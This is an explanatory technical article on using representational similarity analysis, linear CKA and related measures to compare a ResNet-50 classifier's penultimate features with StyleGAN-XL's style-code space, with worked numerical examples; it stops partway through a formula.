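# Representational similarity analysis between a classifier's features and a generative model's latent space

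## What are the two spaces, and why compare them?

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares two systems that process the same set of items, such as two neural networks that process the same images. For each pair of images, RSA measures how similar the two are inside each network. It then computes how closely the two sets of measurements agree. RSA does not match parts of one network to parts of the other.

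One use of RSA is to compare an image classifier, which assigns a label to a picture, with an image generator, which produces a picture from a list of numbers. The two networks run in opposite directions, but if they arrange images in a similar way, it may be possible to translate the classifier's internal activity into the generator's input and look at the picture it produces.

### The classifier's features

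A classifier passes an image through a long series of layers, each of which computes new numbers (activations) from those of the layer before. A standard example is ResNet-50. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, introduced the ResNet family and trained it on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. In the 50-layer version the last convolutional stage outputs 2,048 grids of 7 by 7 numbers. Each grid, or feature map, gives the strength of one learned pattern at 49 positions in the image. The network then averages every grid to a single number:

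$$r_k = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i=1}^{7}\sum_{j=1}^{7} a_k(i,j), \qquad k = 1,\dots,2048,$$

where $a_k(i,j)$ is the activation of map $k$ at position $(i,j)$. These 2,048 averages are the units of the penultimate layer. Taken as a vector $r$, they are the classifier features of the image, and the space of such vectors is space R.

The only remaining step is the final layer, which computes a weighted sum of the 2,048 numbers for each class and turns the 1,000 sums into probabilities with a function called softmax. So anything in the image that affects the predicted label must be present in $r$, in a form that a weighted sum can pick up. That makes the penultimate layer an obvious place to look for what the classifier has learned. Each block of the network ends by setting negative values to zero, so no entry of $r$ is negative, which matters later.

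### The generator's latent space

The generators come from generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains a generator, which produces images, against a discriminator, which learns to tell those images from real ones. The generator's input is a vector, and the space of such vectors is a latent space. In most GANs the vector is random noise, $z$, drawn from a simple distribution such as the normal.

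*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, which adds a stage between the noise vector $z$ and the image. A small "mapping network" of eight layers turns $z$ into a second vector, the style code $w$, which controls the image. The space of style codes is called space W.

StyleGAN-XL, which Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger (2022), in *StyleGAN-XL*, built to cover all of ImageNet, makes an image as follows. The program draws a noise vector $z$ of 64 numbers. It picks a class, say "goldfish", and looks up the class embedding $c$, a learned vector that stands for that class. The mapping network $G_m$ takes in both and outputs a style code of 512 numbers. The synthesis network $G_s$ starts from a fixed kind of spatial pattern and builds the picture up through a stack of convolutional layers, and at each layer $w$ rescales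 the convolution's weights, which strengthens some feature maps and weakens others. In symbols,

$$w = G_m(z, c), \qquad I = G_s(w).$$

W suits the comparison with the classifier better than the noise space does, because directions in W correspond more closely to single properties of the image. The noise has to follow a fixed distribution, and Karras and colleagues argue that this warps the space. Suppose the training photographs contain long-haired women and short-haired men and women, but no long-haired men. The noise distribution leaves no gap for the missing combination, so the mapping from noise to images must curve to exclude it. W doesn't have to follow a fixed distribution, so the mapping network can undo much of the warping.

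W also has to hold information that a classifier doesn't need. When Karras and colleagues copied part of one face's style into another's, the coarse-layer styles carried over pose and face shape, while the finest-layer styles carried over mainly the colour scheme. A classifier needs only the information that separates its 1,000 classes, and for many of them pose is a nuisance. The two designs don't guarantee that R and W arrange images in similar ways.

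### Turning activations into pictures

A person can't interpret a list of 2,048 activations by reading it. Older tools such as GradCAM mark the region of an image that mattered to a decision, but they don't show which property of the region mattered, such as the size or colour of the ears. *Linking in Style* (Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube, 2024) proposed using a generator instead. It fits a map, called a linking network, from classifier features to style codes. One can then take the features of an image, raise the activation of a single unit, translate the altered vector into W and render it with StyleGAN-XL. Changing one unit of ResNet-50 visibly changed the size of the cap, in the same way across several kinds of fungus. Earlier GANs mostly covered one category of image each, so this kind of tool needed a lot of retraining, whereas StyleGAN-XL has a single latent space for all ImageNet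 classes.

A realistic picture is poor evidence that the translation was faithful, because a good generator produces plausible images from a great many style codes, including codes from a bad translation. It would help to have some reason, independent of how the pictures look, to think that R and W are organised alike. Wehrheim and colleagues used RSA for this purpose when they compared ResNet-50 with StyleGAN-XL, reasoning that a simple map may exist if the two spaces are similar enough.

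### Why the coordinates do not line up

The vectors $r$ and $w$ for the same image can't be compared entry by entry, because one has 2,048 entries and the other 512. Cutting the longer one down would not help, because the order of the entries is arbitrary, and unit 17 of one has no special relation to coordinate 17 of the other. If someone shuffled the 2,048 units of ResNet-50 and shuffled the weights of the final layer in the same way, every prediction would stay the same.

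The scale of each classifier unit is also arbitrary, since multiplying its output by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten doesn't change the classifier's predictions. Classifier features are never negative, but StyleGAN's latent values can be, because the last operation of its mapping network only shrinks negative values.

The axes of W are no better fixed. At each layer of the synthesis network a learned matrix $A$ acts on the style code. Replace every code $w$ by $Mw$, for any invertible matrix $M$, and every $A$ by $AM^{-1}$. Then

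$$AM^{-1}(Mw) = Aw,$$

and the generator produces exactly the same pictures from different-looking codes.

Shuffling the units or rotating the space doesn't change the distances between images. If two photographs of terriers lie close together in R and a photograph of a truck lies far from both, this is still true after the units are renumbered. The representational geometry of a set of images is their arrangement in a space, as given by all their pairwise distances. Its form doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, so a hundred images have 4,950 pairwise distances in both R and W.

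This does not remove all the arbitrariness. A matrix $M$ that stretches W along one axis changes the distances between style codes but leaves every picture unchanged. Training limits this freedom somewhat. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine and colleagues, 2019) introduced a penalty called path length regularisation, which pushes the generator towards changing the image by a fixed amount for each fixed-size step in W. StyleGAN-XL also uses this penalty, so distances in its W space have some relation to visible change. Still, the geometry of a latent space depends partly on how the network happens to encode its images, not only on which images it can make.

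### Making pairs from generated images

To compare geometries one needs the same images in both spaces. With a generator at hand this is easy. Draw $z$ and pick a class; compute $w$ and keep it; generate the image; feed the image to the classifier; record the activations of the penultimate layer. Writing $C$ for the classifier up to that layer,

$$w \;\to\; I = G_s(w) \;\to\; r = C(I).$$

Each run yields one pair $(w, r)$. The style code is exact because the image was generated from it. Generating images is also fast. Sauer and colleagues report 0.07 seconds for an image of 256 by 256 pixels on a single graphics processor, so 5,000 images take about six minutes. To fit their linking network, Wehrheim and colleagues generated 5,000 images per class for several classes, all of which ResNet-50 had classified correctly. Such a set excludes images on which the generator's class and the classifier's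 label disagree, which presumably makes the two spaces look somewhat better matched than they are.

The classifier computes its features from an image generated from the style code, so the features are a function of the style code and the two must be related. For a fixed class, all variation in $w$ comes from the 64 numbers in $z$. The style codes of one class can therefore fill at most a 64-dimensional surface within the 512 dimensions of W, and the features of the resulting images can fill at most a 64-dimensional surface within the 2,048 dimensions of R. It remains open whether the relation between style codes and features is simple enough to preserve the geometry.

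Generated images are not a representative sample of photographs. Recall, a metric that estimates how much of the real data lies within a generator's range, is 0.53 for StyleGAN-XL at 256 by 256 pixels. Wehrheim and colleagues say they used only generated images because current generators have limited diversity, and they do not claim the method is ready for real images.

### Real images

With a photograph the order of events is reversed: the picture exists and the style code has to be found. A GAN has no built-in way back from image to latent space, as Creswell and Bharath (2018), in *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network*, point out. Researchers call the search for a code "inversion". Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GAN Inversion*, define it as a minimisation, which for a code in W reads

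$$w^* = \arg\min_{w}\; \ell\big(G_s(w),\, x\big),$$

where $x$ is the photograph and $\ell$ measures how different two images are. The problem is non-convex, meaning that a search can settle in a valley that is not the lowest one, and the result depends heavily on where the search begins. One can train an encoder to guess the code in a single pass, which is fast and loses detail, or one can optimise the code for each image separately, which is slow and more accurate. Hybrid methods start from the encoder's guess and refine it.

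Karras and colleagues ran the same search on generated and real images with StyleGAN2, their improved generator. It reproduced the generated images almost perfectly, but its reconstructions of real images differed clearly from the originals, even though those came from the generator's own training set. For StyleGAN-XL, Sauer and colleagues inverted 5,000 ImageNet validation images and reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 13.45 decibels, an improvement on the 10.85 for BigGAN, an older generator. A ratio of 13.45 decibels still corresponds to a typical pixel error of about a fifth of the full brightness range.

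Some methods reproduce a photograph more closely, but each has a drawback for comparing geometries. One method allows a separate style code for every layer, which turns 512 numbers into 18 × 512 = 9,216 for an 18-layer generator. Karras and colleagues avoid this in their StyleGAN2 experiments because the larger space can also fit arbitrary images that should have no code. *In-Domain GAN Inversion for Faithful Reconstruction and Editability* (2023) reports a trade-off between how well a code reproduces the image and how well it supports later editing. Pivotal tuning keeps an approximate code and adjusts the generator around it to reproduce the photograph more accurately, which leaves the code as approximate as before.

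A further problem affects only comparisons with a classifier. Sauer and colleagues' search minimises LPIPS, a measure of image difference that relies on a trained classifier's features, and uses another classifier to guess the class from which to start. The resulting style codes are therefore already influenced by classifier features, so some of any agreement with ResNet-50's geometry could come from the search.

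The same difficulty arises in diffusion models, a newer kind of generator that builds an image by removing noise step by step. Inversion here means recovering the initial noise, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) find in *Image Inversion* that there is still a trade-off between accuracy and editability.

### Correlation and distance

We still need to define "alike" for two lists of numbers. Let $a$ and $b$ be lists of length $n$, with means $\bar a$ and $\bar b$. They might be the classifier features of two images, or two long lists of pairwise similarities.

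Pearson correlation measures how closely the two lists rise and fall together in a straight-line relation:

$$\mathrm{corr}(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}.$$

It runs from −1 to 1. Adding a constant to one list, or multiplying it by a positive constant, makes no difference.

Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation applied to ranks. Replace the smallest number in each list by 1, the next by 2 and so on, and then correlate. If no list contains ties, and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks at position $i$, the formula reduces to

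$$\rho(a,b) = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

It equals 1 whenever the two lists have the same order, however uneven the steps.

Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line distance, extended to $n$ dimensions:

$$d(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}.$$

It is zero for identical lists and has no upper limit, and it does depend on scale.

Take $a = (1,2,3)$, $b = (2,4,6)$ and $c = (1,2,9)$. The Pearson correlation between $a$ and $b$ is exactly 1, but the Euclidean distance between them is 3.74. The Pearson correlation between $a$ and $c$ is 0.92 because the last entry of $c$ is disproportionately large. Their Spearman correlation is still 1 because their entries are in the same order, and the distance between them is 6.

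## How does RSA turn two spaces into one number?

RSA uses two similarity measures. The within-space measure compares pairs of images inside each space, and the between-matrix measure compares the two resulting matrices. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of methods for comparing neural networks, calls them the inner and outer similarity functions. One can choose them independently, for example Euclidean distance for the images and Spearman correlation for the matrices.

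### The procedure

Take $n$ images, each with its classifier features $r_i$ and its style code $w_i$. Compute the distance between every two images in R and write it into a table with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, so that row $i$, column $j$ holds the distance between images $i$ and $j$. This table is the dissimilarity matrix of R. Then do the same in W, with the images in the same order:

$$D^R_{ij} = d(r_i, r_j), \qquad D^W_{ij} = d(w_i, w_j).$$

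Each cell now refers to the same two images in both matrices, so the matrices can be compared even though one space has 2,048 units and the other has 512 coordinates. Similarity matrices, such as those filled with Pearson correlations between feature vectors, would also work if both spaces used them. If one matrix held similarities and the other held distances, well-matched spaces would produce a negative score.

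More than half of each table is redundant. The distance from image 3 to image 8 is also the distance from image 8 to image 3, so the upper right triangle mirrors the lower left. The diagonal holds the distance of each image from itself, which is zero. RSA therefore keeps one triangle without the diagonal, which leaves $n(n-1)/2$ values, and flattens it by writing the values out row by row as a list. If $v^R$ and $v^W$ are the two lists, the score is

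$$\mathrm{RSA}(R, W) = \mathrm{corr}(v^R, v^W).$$

Four images give lists of 6 values, and 5,000 give about 12.5 million.

Including the diagonal inflates the correlation, because its zeros match for any two networks and no distance is smaller than zero. The US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) tells students in its course slides to always exclude it. Keeping both triangles is less harmful because it doesn't change the coefficient, but it counts every value twice and so doubles the apparent number of observations.

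Even a single triangle of the matrix has more entries than independent observations. Each image takes part in $n-1$ pairs, so if its position in the space changes, all of those entries can change together. Van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues (2025), in *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, make the same point about brain data, where all the distances that involve one picture depend on the same measurements. The textbook significance test for a correlation assumes independent observations, so it is not valid for an RSA score.

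### Where the idea comes from

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) introduced this form of the method in *Representational similarity analysis*. They wanted to test computational models against recordings of brain activity, but nobody knows which unit in a model should be matched with which cell or voxel (a small block of tissue that a brain scanner can tell apart) in a recording. The same problem arises when comparing two people, two species or two recording techniques. They proposed computing a dissimilarity matrix for each system and comparing the matrices instead of the activity patterns. They demonstrated the method by comparing brain scans of people looking at pictures of objects with models of widely varying complexity.

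Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, traces RSA back to a 1970 paper by the psychologists Shepard and Chipman, whose title includes the phrase "second-order isomorphism of internal representations." An isomorphism is a correspondence that preserves structure. A second-order isomorphism requires the relations among representations to match the relations among the things they represent. For example, the memory of Colorado's outline should be close to the memory of Wyoming's, because both states are roughly rectangular, and far from the memory of Florida's. A first-order isomorphism would require each representation to resemble the thing itself, so the memory of Colorado would, implausibly, have to be roughly rectangular.

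When RSA compares a classifier with a generator, it measures how well the similarities between images in one network match those in the other. It does not compare either set with relations among things in the world. The two sets could therefore match closely even if both differ from the similarities a person would see.

Most of the options in use today were already available in 2008. van den Bosch and colleagues credit the original paper with Euclidean and correlation distance for measuring distances within a space, and with Pearson and Spearman correlation for comparing matrices. Many later refinements deal with measurement noise, which inflates distances between brain patterns. These refinements matter little here because a trained network with fixed weights always computes the same features for the same image.

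### Four images worked through

Suppose that A and B are pictures of dogs and C and D are pictures of mushrooms. To keep the arithmetic short, let R have three dimensions and W two:

| Image | Position in R | Position in W |
|---|---|---|
| A (dog) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| B (dog) | (0, 0, 1) | (2, 0) |
| C (mushroom) | (4, 3, 0) | (0, 6) |
| D (mushroom) | (4, 3, 2) | (1, 6) |

The distance between A and D in R is $\sqrt{4^2+3^2+2^2} = \sqrt{29} \approx 5.39$, and in W it is $\sqrt{1^2+6^2} = \sqrt{37} \approx 6.08$. The distances for the other five pairs are calculated the same way. The ranks run from the closest pair to the most distant, and tied pairs each get the average of the ranks they occupy.

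| Pair | Distance in R | Distance in W | Rank in R | Rank in W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1 | 2 |
| A, C | 5.00 | 6.00 | 3 | 3 |
| A, D | 5.39 | 6.08 | 6 | 4.5 |
| B, C | 5.10 | 6.32 | 4.5 | 6 |
| B, D | 5.10 | 6.08 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| C, D | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |

For the Pearson correlation, subtract from each distance the mean of its column, 3.93 in R and 4.58 in W. Multiplying the two deviations of each pair and adding up the six products gives 21.97. The squared deviations add up to 18.31 in R and 29.05 in W, so

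$$\mathrm{corr}(v^R, v^W) = \frac{21.97}{\sqrt{18.31 \times 29.05}} \approx 0.95.$$

The Spearman correlation is the same calculation on the ranks. Both columns of ranks have a mean of 3.5 and squared deviations that add up to 17, and the products of the deviations add up to 13.75. The result is $13.75/17 \approx 0.81$. (Because of the ties, the shortcut formula with $d_i^2$ would be slightly off, at 0.814 instead of 0.809.)

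Almost all of the 0.95 score comes from dogs being far from mushrooms in both spaces. The finer distances don't match. The two dogs are closer together than the two mushrooms in R, but farther apart than them in W, and the distances of the four dog-mushroom pairs, taken alone, correlate at about 0.01.

In the same example, including the diagonal adds four zeros to each list and raises the Pearson correlation from 0.95 to 0.98, although nothing about the images has changed.

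### Which changes to a space leave the score alone

Some changes to a space have no effect on the Euclidean version of RSA. Adding the same vector to every image's position is one of them, because the vector cancels when one position is subtracted from another. Rotating the space is another. If $Q$ is a rotation or a reflection, then

$$\lVert Qa - Qb \rVert = \lVert Q(a-b) \rVert = \lVert a-b \rVert.$$

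Renumbering a classifier's units is a special case of this, so the arbitrary order of the 2,048 units doesn't matter. Uniform scaling, which multiplies every coordinate by the same positive number, multiplies all the distances by that number too. A correlation doesn't depend on the units of either list, so the two spaces can have quite different overall scales.

Stretching a single axis, by contrast, can change the score. Tripling the first coordinate of W in the example moves B to (6, 0) and D to (3, 6). The two dogs are then as far apart as dog A and mushroom C, and the Pearson score drops from 0.95 to 0.62. If the coordinate is multiplied by six instead, the score drops to −0.08.

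Stretching W can change the score without changing any picture, if the synthesis network is adjusted to match. Two generators that produce identical pictures could therefore receive scores of 0.95 and −0.08 against the same classifier. StyleGAN-XL's path length penalty makes such extreme cases less likely. Rescaling a classifier unit can shift the score in the same way.

A low score is therefore weak evidence that two spaces hold different information, because they may hold the same information along axes of different length. The dependence on stretching is partly useful, though, because a measure that ignored every invertible linear change would also ignore which differences between images are large and which are small, and RSA is meant to compare those differences. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the matrix as capturing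 which distinctions between stimuli a representation emphasises and which it plays down.

### Pearson, Spearman or Kendall

The final step of RSA compares two lists of distances, and the options differ in how strict a relation they require. The strictest common option is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}},$$

which is Pearson correlation without the subtraction of the means. It reaches 1 only if the distances in W are proportional to those in R. But distances are never negative, so the cosine of two lists of distances tends to be high for almost any pair of spaces. In the four-image example it is 0.99.

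Pearson correlation also requires a straight-line relation, but the line need not pass through zero.

Nothing in the design of the two networks suggests that their distances should be linearly related. Training pushes the classifier to spread the classes apart, but nothing requires the generator to spread them in the same proportion. If W compressed the large distances of R but kept their order, the relation would be a curve, and the Pearson score would fall below 1 even though the pairs had the same ranking in both spaces. The NIMH slides recommend rank correlation as the default for a similar reason: a distance of 4 means twice as much as a distance of 2 only if features add up linearly to produce the measured pattern. van den Bosch and colleagues recommend ranks when a model predicts only the order of the distances, for example that pairs within a category are closer than pairs across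 categories.

Spearman correlation uses only the order of the distances, so it ignores how much they differ. Suppose the mushrooms were 1.99 apart in W instead of 1.00, while the dogs stayed 2.00 apart. The two distances would then be almost equal, but their ranks would not change, and the Spearman score would still be 0.81.

Kendall's correlation, written τ (tau), also uses only the order, and it is easier to interpret. It takes two pairs of images at a time and checks whether the pair that is closer in R is also the closer one in W. Six pairs of images can be matched up in 15 ways. In the example 11 of these comparisons agree, 2 disagree and 2 involve a tie. The version called $\tau_a$ divides by all 15 comparisons, and $\tau_b$ corrects the divisor for ties:

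$$\tau_a = \frac{11-2}{15} = 0.60, \qquad \tau_b = \frac{11-2}{\sqrt{14 \times 14}} \approx 0.64.$$

These values are well below the Spearman score, but the two coefficients are on different scales, so the gap doesn't show how good the match is.

Ties are the main reason to prefer one rank correlation to another. Some models in neuroscience predict a matrix with only two values, one for pairs within a category and one for pairs across categories, so nearly all the ranks are tied. van den Bosch and colleagues warn that Spearman correlation and $\tau_b$ favour such models. They recommend $\rho_a$, the average Spearman correlation over random tie-breaks. In the example, $\rho_a$ is 0.79. It also takes less computation than a direct count for Kendall's $\tau$, which involves some 12 million comparisons for a hundred images. Ties hardly matter when comparing R and W, because distances between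 real activation vectors are almost never exactly equal.

How much the choice between Pearson and Spearman correlation matters depends on the data. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) used RSA with Pearson correlation to compare many small regions of the human brain with one another and with vision and language models, then repeated the analysis with Spearman. Across brain regions, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.99, so the same regions scored high and low under both measures, though the scores themselves may have differed. In the four-image example, the difference between 0.95 and 0.81 is large because the images form two tight clusters that are far apart. Pearson correlation uses the full size of the resulting gap in the distances, while Spearman reduces it to a single step in rank.

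When comparing a classifier with a generator, it seems best to compute both Pearson and Spearman scores. A Pearson score far above the Spearman score would suggest that a few large gaps account for much of the agreement.

### Linear CKA and the RV coefficient

Machine-learning researchers often use a different-looking measure, linear centred kernel alignment (linear CKA), which, according to *ReSi*, Kornblith and colleagues proposed for comparing networks in 2019. It starts from inner products instead of distances. Let $X$ be the table with one row per image and one column per classifier unit, and $Y$ the same table for the style codes. Subtract from each column its mean over the images. Then, in the form given by *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019),

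$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \; \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries of a matrix.

At first sight this has little to do with pairs of images. The entries of $X^\top Y$ relate each classifier unit to each coordinate of W. The link is the identity

$$\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top) = \sum_{i,j} (XX^\top)_{ij}\,(YY^\top)_{ij}.$$

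The matrix $XX^\top$ is a similarity matrix whose entry $(i,j)$ is the inner product of the centred features of images $i$ and $j$. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, diagonals included. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) therefore treats RSA and linear CKA as closely related ways of comparing these two matrices. Because $\langle XX^\top, YY^\top \rangle_F = \|X^\top Y\|_F^2$, the numerator of linear CKA can be computed from $X^\top Y$, which saves memory. With 5,000 images, $XX^\top$ has 25 million entries, while $X^\top Y$ has 2,048 × 512, or about one million, however many images there are.

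The RV coefficient, which statisticians introduced in the 1970s as a correlation between two tables of data, is the same quantity in another notation. With $S_{XY} = X^\top Y/(n-1)$ for the covariances between the columns of $X$ and those of $Y$, and $S_{XX}$ and $S_{YY}$ for the covariances within each table,

$$\mathrm{RV}(X,Y) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(S_{XY} S_{YX})}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(S_{XX}^2)\,\mathrm{tr}(S_{YY}^2)}}.$$

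The factors of $n-1$ cancel, and what remains is the formula for linear CKA. The two always coincide on centred data.

RSA and linear CKA coincide only under particular conditions, which Williams works out. Write $K = XX^\top$ for the matrix of inner products. The squared Euclidean distance between images $i$ and $j$ is

$$D_{ij} = K_{ii} + K_{jj} - 2K_{ij}.$$

Centring the matrix means subtracting the row mean and the column mean from each entry, then adding back the overall mean. This removes both $K_{ii}$ and $K_{jj}$, because $K_{ii}$ is constant along row $i$ and $K_{jj}$ is constant down column $j$. The result is $CDC = -2\,CKC$, where $C$ is the centring matrix. The factor −2 appears for both spaces, so it cancels in the cosine. RSA therefore equals linear CKA if it uses squared Euclidean distances, centres both matrices in this way and compares them in full by cosine similarity.

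Squared Euclidean distance is a popular choice in RSA, and Williams describes typical implementations as comparing the full matrices by cosine similarity, so they differ from CKA only in lacking the centring. The version in the four-image example differs in more ways. It uses unsquared distances, and Pearson correlation subtracts one overall mean from the triangle, whereas CKA subtracts a separate mean for every row and column. An example with three images shows how far the results can diverge. The images lie on a line at 1, −1 and 0 in one space and at 1, 1 and −2 in the other, so the squared distances for the pairs (1,2), (1,3) and (2,3) are (4, 1, 1) in the first space and (0, 9, 9) in the second.

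- The cosine similarity of these lists is 1/3. Williams gives an example with the same values and notes that three points in a plane can never score lower without centring, so a third is the floor and not a sign of partial agreement.
- Their Pearson correlation is −1, because the pair that is farthest apart in one space coincides in the other.
- Linear CKA is 0, because the positions in the two spaces are uncorrelated.

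Linear CKA runs from 0 to 1, so it cannot show the reversal that gives a Pearson correlation of −1, but its zero is easy to interpret, since it means that no unit of one network correlates with any coordinate of the other over these images. Van den Bosch and colleagues give another argument for it. One can correct the cosine similarity of two dissimilarity matrices for the related errors of pairs that share an image, and if the noise is independent and of equal size throughout, the corrected measure is equivalent to linear CKA. They report that this kind of correction makes comparisons between models more reliable. Network activations contain no such noise, so the argument is weaker for R and W than for brain scans.

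The equivalence also has a non-linear form. CKA can replace the inner product with a kernel such as $k(x,x') = \exp(-\lVert x-x' \rVert^2/\ell)$, which is 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as they move apart, with the constant $\ell$ setting the rate. Williams shows that this is equivalent to RSA on the values $2 - 2k$ after centring. The values $2 - 2k$ grow with distance when two images are close but level off near 2 when they are far apart, so the measure mostly reflects which images are near neighbours. Lin (2023), in *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond*, developed a similar variant of RSA by applying functions of this kind directly to the dissimilarity matrix.

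Like Euclidean RSA, linear CKA is unaffected by shifts, rotations and uniform scaling but depends on the relative lengths of the axes. In the four-image example it is 0.99, and it falls to 0.45 when the first axis of W becomes six times as long. The 0.99 is higher than the Pearson score of 0.95 partly because distances are squared. Squaring turns a between-class distance of 5 into 25 but leaves a within-class distance of 1 unchanged, so the axis that separates dogs from mushrooms outweighs everything else.

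*Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* found the same tendency on a larger scale. When it replaced Pearson RSA with CKA, the two sets of scores still correlated at 0.91 across regions, but CKA raised the scores of a higher visual region and lowered those of the early visual areas. The paper attributes this to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant components. A classifier's penultimate layer probably has such components, because the classifier's task is to separate classes. A CKA of 0.9 from one comparison of a classifier with a generator therefore doesn't indicate the same degree of agreement as an RSA score of 0.9 from another.

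## Should similarity within each space be measured by correlation or by distance?

The example with dogs and mushrooms used Euclidean distance inside both spaces, but *Measures of Neural Similarity* calls Pearson correlation the default choice in brain research. The paper compares it with other measures on two sets of brain scans. In one set, Euclidean distance, cosine similarity and many others described the brain's similarities better than Pearson correlation did. In the other, only five measures did better, and cosine similarity was not one of them. Since the best measure differs between data sets, the choice for R and W has to depend on what each measure discards.

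### Three short vectors

Take $a=(1,2,3)$ and $b=(2,4,6)$ again, and add $d=(3,2,1)$, which is $a$ in reverse order.

| Pair | Pearson correlation | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 1 | 1 | 3.74 |
| a, d | −1 | 0.71 | 2.83 |
| b, d | −1 | 0.71 | 5.48 |

Under correlation, $b$ is identical to $a$ and $d$ is its exact opposite, but under Euclidean distance $d$ is closer to $a$ than $b$ is. If the entries were the activations of three classifier units, $b$ would represent an image with the same mix of features as $a$ at twice the strength, and $d$ would represent one with a different mix at the same overall strength. Which is more like $a$ depends on whether one cares about the mix or the strength.

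Pearson correlation discards each vector's length and mean, while cosine similarity discards only the length. Cosine similarity gives $a$ and $d$ a fairly high 0.71 because all their entries are positive, so both vectors point into the positive orthant.

Euclidean distance keeps length and mean. The law of cosines shows how length and angle combine:

$$\lVert a-b\rVert^2=\lVert a\rVert^2+\lVert b\rVert^2-2\,\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert\cos(a,b).$$

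According to 2014 workshop slides from the MRC CBU, a brain-research unit in Cambridge, Euclidean distance between brain patterns is invariant to baseline shifts, while correlation distance is invariant to differences in scaling.

### Correlation is a distance between normalised vectors

Subtract from each vector its own mean, then divide it by its length. Call the results $u$ and $v$. Both have length 1, and their inner product is by definition the Pearson correlation $r$ of the original vectors. So

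$$\lVert u-v\rVert^2=\lVert u\rVert^2+\lVert v\rVert^2-2\,u\cdot v=2(1-r).$$

In the example, $a$ and $b$ both become $(-0.71,\,0,\,0.71)$, so the distance between them is 0. The vector $d$ becomes $(0.71,\,0,\,-0.71)$, and its squared distance from $a$ is 4, which is $2(1-(-1))$. If one skips the centring and only divides by the length, the squared distance is $2(1-\cos)$.

The correlation distance, $1-r$, ranks pairs of images in the same order as the Euclidean distance between $u$ and $v$, so an RSA score based on Spearman correlation is the same for both. A Pearson score can differ a little, because $1-r$ is proportional to the square of the Euclidean distance.

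Correlation increases with similarity while distance decreases, so using correlation in one space and distance in the other reverses the sign of the RSA score. Converting $r$ to $1-r$ corrects the sign, but correlation distance and Euclidean distance are still different measures. For the pairs (a,b), (a,d) and (b,d), the Euclidean distances are (3.74, 2.83, 5.48) and the correlation distances are (0, 2, 2). These two lists correlate at 0.18, although they describe the same three vectors. Filling the matrix of R with correlation distances and the matrix of W with Euclidean distances could therefore produce a low score even if the two spaces match perfectly.

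### Rotating the axes

Like Euclidean distance, cosine similarity stays the same when the space is rotated, because it depends only on the angle between two vectors. Pearson correlation across units can change. For example, rotating the example space by 90 degrees in the plane of its first two coordinates takes $(x,y,z)$ to $(-y,x,z)$, so $a$ becomes $(-2,1,3)$ and $d$ becomes $(-2,3,1)$. Their distance is still 2.83 and their cosine still 0.71, but their Pearson correlation goes from −1 to 0.68.

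Rotation can change the correlations because correlation centres each vector. Subtracting a vector's mean from all its entries removes the part of the vector that lies along the diagonal $(1,1,1)$. A rotation moves the image vectors but not this diagonal, so centring then removes a different part of each vector. Renumbering the units doesn't change the correlations, because the diagonal has the same entry for every unit.

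There is some reason to treat the units as the right axes for R. The network sets negative values to zero in each unit separately, and rotating the features would generally produce negative values, which this network can't output. The axes of W are arbitrary, so the average of a style code's 512 coordinates has no meaning for the image. Two generators with identical output could have different Pearson matrices just because their axes point in different directions.

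Pearson correlation and cosine similarity will nearly coincide in W if the style codes point in random directions, because a randomly oriented vector in 512 dimensions has on average only 1/512 of its squared length along the diagonal. They will differ more if the codes share a large component along the diagonal, which one can check by comparing the two matrices.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) prefer Pearson correlation in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. They fine-tuned vision networks to match people's judgements of which images are alike, then used RSA with Pearson correlation matrices to compare the networks with human ratings. They state in the supplement that Pearson correlation and cosine similarity rank pairs in the same order, and that Pearson correlation is more robust because it centres the vectors, but the supplement includes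 no test of either claim.

Pearson correlation and cosine similarity do not always rank vectors in the same order. For example, $(2,3,4)$ is more similar to $(1,2,3)$ than $(1,2,3.5)$ is by Pearson correlation (1 against 0.993), but less similar by cosine similarity (0.993 against 0.997). Pearson correlation is more robust to a constant added to all the units of a single image, but less robust to rotation, which is the more relevant problem for a latent space.

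### Strength and offset in the classifier's features

Since no classifier feature is negative, the cosine similarity of two images in R can't fall below 0, and even unrelated images can score well above it. Suppose that the activations of two images are independent of each other, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ across units. Their cosine similarity is then about

$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2+\sigma^2},$$

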